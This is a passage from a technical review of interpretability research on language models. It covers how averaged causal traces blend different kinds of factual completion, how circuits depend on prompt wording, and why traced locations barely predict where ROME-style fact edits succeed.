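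The paper looks for three kinds of shortcut. The answer may repeat part of the name, as when GPT-2 XL completes "Olre Hellspirit was originally from" with "Hell". The name may suggest a place. Or the template may suggest the answer whoever the subject is. For example, GPT-2 XL predicts Canadian citizenship for the invented Balo Windhair, and "Canada" is also a likely prediction when a pronoun replaces the name. Invented names are useful because the model can't have memorised facts about people who don't exist.

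The sets cover seven relations, such as place of birth and country of origin. Models learn different facts and have different biases, so Saynova and colleagues built separate sets for GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models.

### The trace of each type

For each type, they averaged the fractional effects of restoring MLP outputs over 1,000 prompts. The four averages for GPT-2 XL looked quite different:

- **Exact recall:** There was a clear peak in the middle layers at the last subject token, as in the original averages. The peak at the last token of the prompt was small.
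- **Heuristics:** No token stood out, although the last subject token mattered more than it did for generic text.
- **Guesswork:** The late layers at the last token mattered most.
- **Generic text:** The late layers at the last token again mattered most, and the last subject token had no important role.

They then averaged the results over 1,000 factual prompts, of which 330 involved exact recall, 340 heuristics and 330 guesswork. The mid-layer peak at the last subject token returned, although 67% of the prompts came from types that don't show it. The Llama 2 models gave similar results.

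Suppose, for example, that at the last subject token, exact recall has a fractional effect of 0.60 at one layer and 0.10 at all others, while the other two types have an effect of 0.10 at every layer. If the three types are mixed equally, the average effect is about 0.27 at that layer and 0.10 elsewhere, so the peak is lower than for exact recall alone but in the same place. A set of prompts that each had a peak of about 0.27 at that layer and 0.10 elsewhere would produce the same curve.

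Saynova and colleagues suggest that exact recall may dominate the mixed average because the model is more confident on prompts it answers that way. Using fractional effects does not rule this out, since Park and Jo found larger fractional effects for confident predictions.

A second method also separated the types. When the researchers stopped the last token from attending to the subject, the answer's probability fell by 80% for exact recall, 40% for guesswork and 7% for generic text. For prompts where the template suggested the answer, the same block made the answer more probable. Geva and colleagues had found a fall of up to 60% in their mixed sample of correct answers, between the figures for exact recall and guesswork.

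They also trained a small neural network to identify the type of a completion from its trace. Its inputs were the effects at every layer for the first subject token, the last subject token and the last token of the prompt. The four types were equally common, so random guessing would have an accuracy of 25%. The network's accuracy was 72% for GPT-2 XL (73% according to the paper's appendix), 78% for Llama 2 7B and 74% for Llama 2 13B. In GPT-2 XL, it correctly classified 91% of the generic text but 55% of the guesswork. On the three factual types alone, its accuracy was 67%.

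Individual traces therefore contain information about the type of completion, but the types also differ in whether their subjects are famous, obscure or invented, so the network may have partly learned to recognise familiar names. The exact-recall set for GPT-2 XL has only 191 facts, with about seven wordings each. If some wordings of a fact were in the training data and others in the test data, the task was easier than it seems. The small number of facts also makes the exact-recall average less precise than an average over 1,000 independent prompts.

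### Were the original averages blends?

Saynova and colleagues checked the 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and found a possible shortcut in 510 of them, or 42%. The template suggested the answer in 335 cases, the name in 155 and both in 20. One example is "Giuseppe Angeli, who has a citizenship of", where the answer is "Italy". Separately, 365 of the 1,209 prompts were about subjects so obscure that GPT-2 XL probably hadn't memorised the fact. About 478 prompts had a well-known subject and no detected shortcut. Saynova and colleagues couldn't check for guesswork, because each fact has only one wording.

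The share of prompts that GPT-2 XL answers by a shortcut could be lower than 42%, because the model may have stored the fact that Giuseppe Angeli is Italian even though a shortcut could also produce that answer. The share could also be higher, because the filters miss some shortcuts. For example, GPT-2 XL confidently linked an invented Nina Schopenhauer to philosophy, presumably because of Arthur Schopenhauer, and no filter detected this. In total, the model gave 1,771 confident answers about invented subjects in which the filters detected no shortcut.

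Saynova and colleagues say that their blend doesn't prove that the earlier averages were blends. Unlike the earlier samples, it includes wrong answers, such as Russia for Sonar Kollektiv, and answers about people who don't exist. Meng and colleagues kept only correct answers about real subjects, so their sample probably contained less guesswork.

The type of completion is also hard to separate from the model's confidence. The main results come from prompts where the model gave its prediction a high probability. When the researchers traced prompts of the same types where the prediction had a low probability, the last token had larger effects. They suggest that their test for confident answers may need improvement, or that models may work differently in these cases.

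The results support the original hypothesis in one respect. If mid-layer MLP modules supply stored facts, their effect should be clearest on the prompts most likely to require recall and absent from generic text, and the traces showed both patterns.

### Recall and regurgitation

An earlier, informal experiment compared factual recall with regurgitation, in which a model completes a familiar string word for word. It used about 40 prompts and added noise to one token in each. In the lower layers of GPT-2 XL, restoring the hidden state of the noised token brought back the answer. In higher layers, restoring the last token did so instead. The handover between the two took place at different depths:

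| Type of prompt | Example | Approximate layers of the handover |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar string | ".co." → "uk" | 7–13 |
| Familiar English phrase | "Make America Great" → "Again" | 15–22 |
| Fact | "The capital city of Wales is called" → "Cardiff" | 25–35 |

An average over all three types would show a gradual handover from about layer 7 to layer 35, which does not happen in any of them. However, the sample was small, and the noise was nearly four times as strong as in the original experiments. The factual prompts were also longer and harder for the model. A few checks suggested that length made little difference, but difficulty could explain some of the pattern.

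### Circuits that depend on the wording

In 2026, researchers looked for similar mixtures, mostly in circuits for tasks other than factual recall. One example is the two groups of grammar templates that Wu and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. They also found that circuits depended on the template in Pythia-160M and in the task of choosing between two names.

Wu and colleagues scored activations using conductance, which corrects a flaw in the standard method based on integrated gradients. Both methods move the input from its corrupted to its clean version in small steps. The standard method multiplies an activation's total change by the average gradient, while conductance multiplies the change in each step by the gradient in that step.

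For example, suppose that over three steps an activation changes by 1/3, 1 and 1/3, while the gradient is 1, 0 and 1. The activation's real contribution to the output is 1/3 + 0 + 1/3, or 0.67, and conductance gives this value. Integrated gradients multiplies the total change, 5/3, by the average gradient, 2/3, and gives 1.11, which would rank the activation above another with a real contribution of 1. Wu and colleagues proved that conductance always ranks components correctly when their contributions simply add up. The differences between templates remained even with conductance.

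They also tested whether a circuit found on one grammar prompt would work on another. One prompt was "The senators like to watch television shows and", and the other began "The teachers the parent". The score was the probability of verbs in the correct form minus that of verbs in the wrong form:

| | Full model | Prompt's own circuit | Other prompt's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators…" | 0.353 | 0.336 | 0.257 |
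| "The teachers…" | 0.120 | 0.072 | −0.224 |

The circuit from the "senators" prompt scored −0.224 on the "teachers" prompt, which means the model favoured the wrong verb form. This shows that the circuit failed to transfer. Wu and colleagues conclude that it pushed the model in the opposite direction to the one intended. But in this test, everything outside the circuit keeps its value from a corrupted prompt that calls for the other verb form, so a circuit that did nothing would probably also get a negative score. To show that the circuit pushed the wrong way, they would need to compare its score with the score in the corrupted run.

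Wu and colleagues think finding one complete circuit for a task may be impossible, because people can express any task in countless ways. They also tested models trained to have mostly zero weights, which tend to have smaller circuits. These models still used different circuits for different templates.

### One circuit for two mechanisms

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, deliberately mixed prompts from different tasks. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, half of the prompts were addition problems and half were questions such as which object is in box D, given a list of boxes and their contents. They searched for one circuit on the mixture and one on each task alone, each with 5% of the model's connections. A score of 1 means a circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than a fully corrupted run.

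| Circuit found on | Score on additions | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Additions | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each task's circuit failed on the other task's prompts, but the circuit from the mixture did well on both. Of its connections, 15% were shared with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the box circuit, 28% with both and 2% with neither. So a high average score is not evidence that a circuit represents a single mechanism.

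Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote variants of four tasks that differed in syntax, complexity or subject matter, found a circuit for each variant, and tested it on related variants. This gave 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit worked on the other variant. In 86, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7, neither did.

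These totals depend heavily on one task, because 101 of the 136 pairs came from the box questions. All nine pairs for a task of continuing a repeated sequence transferred in both directions. A transfer counted as a failure if the loss was larger than sampling error, even if it was modest, but some losses were large. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit for questions about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

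When a circuit transfers in only one direction, the two variants may still share much of their mechanism, because one circuit may contain everything the other needs plus some extra steps. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the strongest evidence of different mechanisms.

### The same component with different inputs

A component can matter equally on two prompts but respond to different information in each. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) report an example in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. Their method traces the circuit for a single prompt from one run of the model. For each attention head that matters, it identifies which earlier components made the head attend to a particular token, and through which directions in the hidden state. They call the contributions along these directions "signals".

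Applying the method to the names task and grouping the prompts by the similarity of their circuits produced clear clusters. The clusters depended on the order of the names in GPT-2 small, but on smaller differences in wording in Pythia-160M. The best way to divide the same prompts therefore differed between two models of similar size.

One of the name mover heads in GPT-2 small was important for both name orders but received very different signals in each. In "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the right answer is Kelly, the second name in the opening pair, and the head responded to a signal that marked the second item of a pair. When the right name came first, the head relied on more general signals about parallel structure. An average effect could be equally large for both orders without showing this difference.

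The descriptions of these signals are tentative because language models wrote and graded them. In GPT-2 small, 63% of the signals had a description that fitted better than chance by the researchers' statistical test. The method also doesn't trace what caused an MLP module to send a signal, which would be a serious gap in a study of factual recall.

### Why other studies find stable circuits

The circuits that Méloux and colleagues found stayed fairly stable when they paraphrased the prompts, with average Jaccard indices between 0.64 and 0.89 depending on the model and task. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier version of the same work as evidence that paraphrasing can change circuits dramatically.

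Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, also found stability, but only at one level of detail. They studied six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models. For each prompt, they selected the 10% of components with the highest scores, then checked how many of these recurred in at least half of the task's prompts. When the components were attention heads and whole MLP modules, the median share was 89%. When they were individual MLP neurons, it was 4%. (A second scoring method gave 78% and 5%.)

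Much of the disagreement between these studies and those that found instability may depend on what each one compared:

| Study | Circuits compared | Level of detail | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Single prompts from different templates | Connections | Almost no overlap between two groups of templates |
| Franco and colleagues | Single prompts | Signals between components | Clusters by name order or wording |
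| Rai and colleagues | Averages over one variant each | Connections | 43 of 136 pairs transferred both ways |
| Méloux and colleagues | Averages over paraphrased datasets | Connections | Average Jaccard index of 0.799 |
| Li and Subramani | Single prompts and the task's common components | Heads and MLP modules, or neurons | 89% recurred, or 4% |

Averaging could explain the stability under paraphrase. Suppose a model uses entirely different connections for two wordings, and every dataset contains both wordings in equal numbers. Each dataset's average circuit will then combine the same two sets of connections, so the circuits will match. If the paraphrased datasets contained similar mixtures of wordings, a high Jaccard index is compatible with the differences that Wu and colleagues found between templates.

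The level of detail explains another part of the disagreement. An MLP module contains thousands of neurons, and two prompts can rely on different neurons in the same module. Many modules also matter for almost any task. Li and Subramani found that disabling a task's own heads and modules reduced its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's. With neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. The second scoring method gave differences of 5.4 points for heads and modules and 26.8 for neurons. A circuit of whole modules can therefore be stable because it includes general-purpose modules.

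Causal tracing usually restores whole MLP outputs, often ten layers at a time, so it can't distinguish facts that use different neurons in the same layers. But it separates token positions, which the circuits in these studies generally do not, so it could detect a difference between "Mitsubishi" and "Electric" that those circuits would not show.

### Extreme scores on single prompts

The extreme scores that Wu and colleagues traced to small denominators came from a measure called unfaithfulness. Let $Q$ be the change in the score for the right answer when the input changes from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. Then

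$$U = \left|\,1 - \frac{Q_{\text{circuit}}}{Q_{\text{model}}}\,\right|$$

A value of 0 means that the circuit responds exactly as the full model does. Consider two invented prompts:

| | $Q_{\text{model}}$ | $Q_{\text{circuit}}$ | Absolute gap | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong response | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| Weak response | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 4.0 |

The circuit is closer to the model on the second prompt, but its unfaithfulness there is 20 times as high. Unfaithfulness can vary even more on real prompts. On one grammar prompt in GPT-2 small, it was 0.27 for a circuit of 31 connections and about 80 for a larger circuit.

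The worst scores tended to come from prompts where the full model hardly responded, although the absolute gaps tended to be larger where it responded strongly. The pattern remained when Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each prompt, so averaging over unlike prompts was not its main cause.

Small denominators are only part of the explanation. When the model's response was weak, the most important connections also accounted for a smaller share of the total score, so a circuit of fixed size left out a larger share of what mattered. Wu and colleagues still consider the extreme scores largely harmless.

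One recommended method is to add up the responses over all prompts before dividing, which is equivalent to taking a ratio of means. But if the model used a different mechanism for a small group of prompts with weak responses, the combined score could easily fail to show it.

### Sorting the prompts first

One remedy is to sort prompts before tracing them and report a separate average for each group. The groups might be types of completion, relations or templates. Researchers can then calculate how much of the variation between prompts the sorting explains:

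$$\sigma^2 = \sum_k w_k\,\sigma_k^2 + \sum_k w_k\,(\mu_k - \mu)^2$$

Here $w_k$ is the share of prompts in group $k$, $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of their effects, and $\mu$ is the overall mean. The second sum is the variance between groups. In the earlier blend example, the three types had mean effects of 0.60, 0.10 and 0.10 at the peak layer, so the variance between groups is 0.056. If the standard deviation within each group were 0.20, the variance within groups would be 0.040, and sorting by type would explain 58% of the total variance.

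The main risk is choosing the wrong groups. Sorting by name order would suit GPT-2 small on the names task but miss the main differences in Pythia-160M. The labels can also be wrong, as with Nina Schopenhauer. Groups may differ in confidence or name length as well as in mechanism. Smaller groups also give less precise averages. Dividing 1,000 prompts into three equal groups makes each average's margin of error about 1.7 times as wide, if the spread within each group stays the same. Researchers who try many ways of sorting will probably find some differences by chance.

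### Clustering prompts by their effects

The alternative is to group prompts by their measured effects. Rai and colleagues scored every connection on each prompt and kept the smallest set that accounted for 99% of the total score. They compressed each resulting pattern to 20 numbers, grouped similar prompts with a standard clustering algorithm, and searched for a circuit in each group.

When they mixed two different tasks, every cluster contained prompts from only one task. For the seven pairs of variants whose circuits had failed to transfer in either direction, between 87% and 100% of the prompts fell into clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups. But only four of these seven pairs showed a clear division between the prompts each circuit worked on, and a fifth showed a weaker one. Random groups showed a division in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs,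 clustering was not consistently better than random grouping.

Clustering prompts by their measured effects can create differences between groups where none exist. Suppose that restoring a component has a true effect of 9 percentage points on every prompt, and that each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. If researchers divide the prompts into those with high and low measured effects, the two groups will average about 11.4 and 6.6 points. Researchers could instead form the groups using half of the noise draws and measure the effects with the other half. Both groups would then average about 9 points.

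Researchers also have to choose the number of clusters. An automatic rule split the variants of a single task into too many groups, so Rai and colleagues set the number themselves, which required knowing how many variants there were. The clusters also depend on accurate scores, and gradient-based scores can be inaccurate for facts. Finally, researchers have to work out what the prompts in each cluster have in common.

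Franco and colleagues represented a cluster by the real circuit that was closest on average to the others, rather than by an average of them. The same approach would work for causal traces. It guarantees that the pattern occurs on at least one prompt, although that prompt may have unusual features.

Neither sorting nor clustering can separate mechanisms that work together on the same prompt. Rai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chughtai and others, which found that models recall facts by adding up contributions from several independent mechanisms. If so, even the trace of a single fact can combine several mechanisms.

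## Does the traced location show where to edit a fact?

The traced location mostly does not show where to edit a single fact. Hase and colleagues found that the tracing effect at a layer of GPT-J barely predicted whether an edit at that layer would succeed. Edits at a fixed early-to-middle layer worked for nearly every fact, including facts whose traces peaked at other layers.

### How ROME replaces a fact

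Meng and colleagues built an editing method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) to test their hypothesis that the middle MLP modules store facts. It changes one matrix, the $W_{\text{out}}$ of a single MLP module. They treat this matrix as a memory that turns a key $k$ (the vector just after the module's nonlinear function) into a value $W_{\text{out}}k$, which is the module's output. To make a model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME takes three steps:

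1. Run the model on "Space Needle" after various short random texts, and average the keys at the last subject token. The result is $k_*$.
2. Search for an output $v_*$ that makes the model predict "Paris" when it replaces the module's normal output at that token. A penalty discourages changes to the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the Space Needle as the same kind of thing.
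3. Change the matrix so that $k_*$ produces $v_*$:

$$\hat{W} = W_{\text{out}} + \frac{(v_* - W_{\text{out}}k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Here $C$ summarises the keys that the module receives on a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, while the outputs for keys unlike $k_*$ change little.

Using ROME also requires choosing a layer to edit, and the default for GPT-J is layer 6, based on averaged traces. Meng and colleagues tested ROME in GPT-2 XL at many combinations of layer and token. On average, edits worked best at the last subject token, and they generalised best to reworded prompts at layer 18. The average effect of restoring MLP outputs peaks at layer 17, and Meng and colleagues took this close match as confirmation that the traced modules store the facts.

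### Edit success fact by fact

Hase and colleagues made the same comparison for individual facts, using 652 that GPT-J completed correctly. They first recorded the layer where each fact's tracing effect peaked. Many peaks were outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT edit. Some were in layers 1 to 3, and others in layers 16 to 20 of the model's 28.

The measurement contributes to this spread. Restoration windows near the bottom and top of the model contain fewer layers, so the peak layers shift when the window size changes. Hase and colleagues also took the largest effect across tokens, so some of the peaks in higher layers may come from tokens after the subject.

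They then used ROME to replace each fact with a false one, at nine different layers in turn. Their rewrite score is the gain in the false object's probability, divided by the largest gain possible:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

If facts are easiest to change where the model stores them, facts with larger tracing effects at layer 6 should have higher rewrite scores when edited at that layer. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6 and near zero at most other layers. The tracing effect at the last subject token alone did not correlate positively with rewrite score at any layer.

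They also combined the results from all the layers and calculated how much of the variance in rewrite scores each factor explained:

| Predictor | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Knowing the tracing effect therefore added 0.1 percentage points. The results were similar for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset, and for a different localisation method that sets activations to zero. Random error in the traces could pull a positive correlation towards zero, but it is unlikely to explain a negative one in a sample of 652.

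### Why the averages agreed

Two averaged curves can match even if the tracing effect doesn't predict which facts are easy to edit. Consider three invented facts and two layers:

| | Tracing effect, layer 6 | Tracing effect, layer 20 | Edit success, layer 6 | Edit success, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Fact B | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Fact C | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
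| Average | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.70 |

A fact's trace can peak at the wrong layer to edit, even though average tracing effect and average edit success are both higher at layer 6. The trace for fact C peaks at layer 20, but editing it there would work less well than editing it at layer 6. Within each layer, edit success is the same for all three facts, whatever their tracing effects. Averaging over facts hides this mismatch because it removes the differences between facts, which matter when choosing a layer for each one.

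### How much could the test have shown?

The average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, layer 28. This affects both of the main results.

The figure of 94.7% probably depends more on layer 28 than on the other layers. The paper's regression errors imply that rewrite scores had a standard deviation of about 0.32. If edits scored 0.98 at eight layers and 0 at layer 28, the standard deviation would be 0.31, so this pattern alone could account for nearly all of the variance. Edits at layer 28 were almost certain to fail, because ROME changes the output at the last subject token and no later attention module can carry that change to the end of the prompt.

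It is therefore fairer to compare the tracing effect with the variance that the choice of layer leaves unexplained. This variance is 5.3% of the total, and tracing explained about 0.1 percentage points of it, or roughly one-fiftieth.

The high scores also leave little variation to predict at the other layers. If nearly every edit succeeds, even a perfect measure of where facts are stored can't correlate strongly with success, so the rewrite scores alone are weak evidence about harder edits.

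Other results in the paper are less affected by this ceiling. For the score that measures whether an edit carries over to reworded prompts, the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 30.3%. Even this small gain may not mean that edits work better where tracing effects are larger, since a negative relationship would also raise the variance explained. Hase and colleagues also repeated the main analysis on 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. Adding the tracing effect raised the variance explained from 92.7% to 92.9%.

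### Editing problems closer to tracing

Unlike causal tracing, ROME works on an intact prompt and promotes a false answer. Hase and colleagues therefore devised four other editing problems, some of them closer to tracing. They tested each with ROME, MEMIT, and ordinary fine-tuning of one layer or five. For a prompt about the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid, the problems are:

| Problem | Goal of the edit | Largest gain from adding the tracing effect (percentage points) |
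|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original) | Make a false answer, "Sweden", more probable | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Make the model give the answer it gave in the corrupted run | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less probable | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more probable | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" more probable when the subject is noisy | 3.2 |

Each gain is the share of variance in rewrite scores explained beyond what the choice of layer explains. The largest gain was for fact forcing with five-layer fine-tuning, where the total variance explained rose from 63.4% to 66.6%. With ROME, the gain for fact forcing was only 0.3 points.

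Fact forcing and fact amplification have the same target and differ only in whether the input contains noise, so the link between editing and tracing seems to come from the noisy input. Fact forcing has little practical use, because nobody needs to correct a model's answers to noisy prompts. Even for fact forcing, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose the layer.

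### Failed localisation or a different question?

One reading of these results is that causal tracing fails to locate facts, because an edit should work best where the model stores the fact. This reading assumes that changing a fact requires changing the weights that store it.

Hase and colleagues reject the assumption that the traced location shows where to edit a fact. On their reading, tracing shows where activations carry information about the fact, while editing shows where changing the weights can alter the answer. An edit at layer 6 can add a vector strong enough to override what other layers contribute, and the weights that originally supplied the answer may remain unchanged.

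Hase and colleagues summarise their hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This resembles the conjecture by Meng and colleagues that any middle MLP module could store a given fact. Meng and colleagues based that conjecture on a study by Zhao and others, but Hase and colleagues read the study in the opposite way. They cite it as evidence that swapping layers arbitrarily does great damage, which would make it surprising if a fact could enter at many different layers.

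An example from Benz and colleagues fits the idea that edits override facts. They used ROME at layer 17 of GPT-2 XL to change Elon Musk's birthplace from South Africa to Germany. To track the answer, they applied the model's final matrix to the hidden state after each layer. "South" became the top token at about layer 42 before the edit, while "Germany" was the top token by layer 24 after it. If the edit had replaced one stored country with another, the new answer should have emerged at a similar depth to the old one. The trace for this fact peaked at layer 7, and editing there gave similar results.

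Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a clearer case of successful edits at arbitrary locations, although they studied truthfulness rather than facts. They used probes to select 16 attention heads, out of 1,024 in Alpaca-7B, that seemed to represent whether an answer is true. Adding a simple vector to these heads' outputs made the model's answers more truthful, while doing the same to random heads often had no noticeable effect. But when they used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads, the random heads worked as well as the selected ones, and both did about as well as an edit that could use every head. Of 24 heads tested individually, five were each enough alone.

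A strong enough edit can succeed in places that have no special connection to the behaviour. ROME also optimises the vector it inserts, so its success at a layer is weak evidence that the layer stored the original fact. By the same reasoning, the lack of correlation between tracing results and edit success is weak evidence that tracing identifies the wrong place. The results do rule out Meng and colleagues' use of editing to confirm a traced location.

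To test causal tracing, researchers need a model in which they already know where a fact is stored. *LACUNA* (2026), a testbed for methods that make models forget information, provides such a model by fixing which parameters will hold new knowledge before the model is trained on it. *LACUNA* points out that checking a localisation method against locations found by another such method would be circular. If the chosen parameters were confined to a few layers, researchers could check whether causal traces peak there.

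### Choosing a layer in practice

Researchers still use averaged traces to choose which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026) describes an editing method that traces 100 prompts in each of six models and edits the run of neighbouring layers with the largest total effect. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the approach to rules, which a model may express as a formula, a description or a worked instance. In GPT-J, the average effects peaked at layers 2 to 4 for formulas and descriptions and at layers 13 to 15 for instances, so the method edits different layers for instances than for the other two forms.

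The results from GPT-J count against choosing a separate layer for each fact, but an averaged trace could still identify a good layer to use for all of them. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) edited facts at every layer with a variant of ROME, then compared the best single layer for a whole dataset with the best layer for each fact. On CounterFact in GPT-2 XL, the single layer had an average success of 0.987, compared with 1.000 for the best layer for each fact. On WikiBio, a dataset of longer biographical text, the figures were 0.826 and 0.890. In practice, using one layer probably lowers success by less than these gaps, because nobody can identify each fact's best layer without trying them all.

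Averaged tracing did not always find that layer. On WikiBio, the layer it selected scored only 0.689. On a question-answering dataset, however, it did better than choosing layers at random. The scores below combine success on the original question, on rewordings and on related questions with the preservation of unrelated facts:

| Model | Random layers | Averaged tracing | Gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|
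| GPT-2 XL | 0.635 | 0.694 | 0.711 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.831 | 0.855 | 0.862 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.709 | 0.751 | 0.782 |

Datta and colleagues developed the gradient method, which compares, for each layer, the weight changes that would affect the old answer with those that would affect the new one. It therefore takes account of the edit, which tracing does not. The random scores are rough because they average only three layers per model. In Gemma3, the traced layer also did worse than the random layers on reworded questions.

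Choosing layers separately for each input has brought mixed results. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares three ways of choosing which layers to edit in Gemma3. Edits succeeded 96.0% of the time when a fast module selected layers for each input, 95.2% with layers chosen by tracing and 94.8% with the last three layers. On a test of how well the edits generalised, the module scored lowest, at 91.1%, compared with 93.3% for tracing and 93.1% for the last three layers.

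Park and Jo found that tracing effect and edit success don't always follow the same pattern, even when both are averaged. Across the layers of the diffusion model LLaDA, the two averages had a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits still worked well in layers where the tracing effect had already fallen. The token with the largest tracing effect may also not be the best one to edit. In DiffuGPT-m, traces peak at the first subject token, but edits succeeded 62% of the time there and 91% at the last subject token. Park and Jo therefore chose the layers for their main experiments by trying edits at each range of four layers on 500 facts and keeping the range that worked best.
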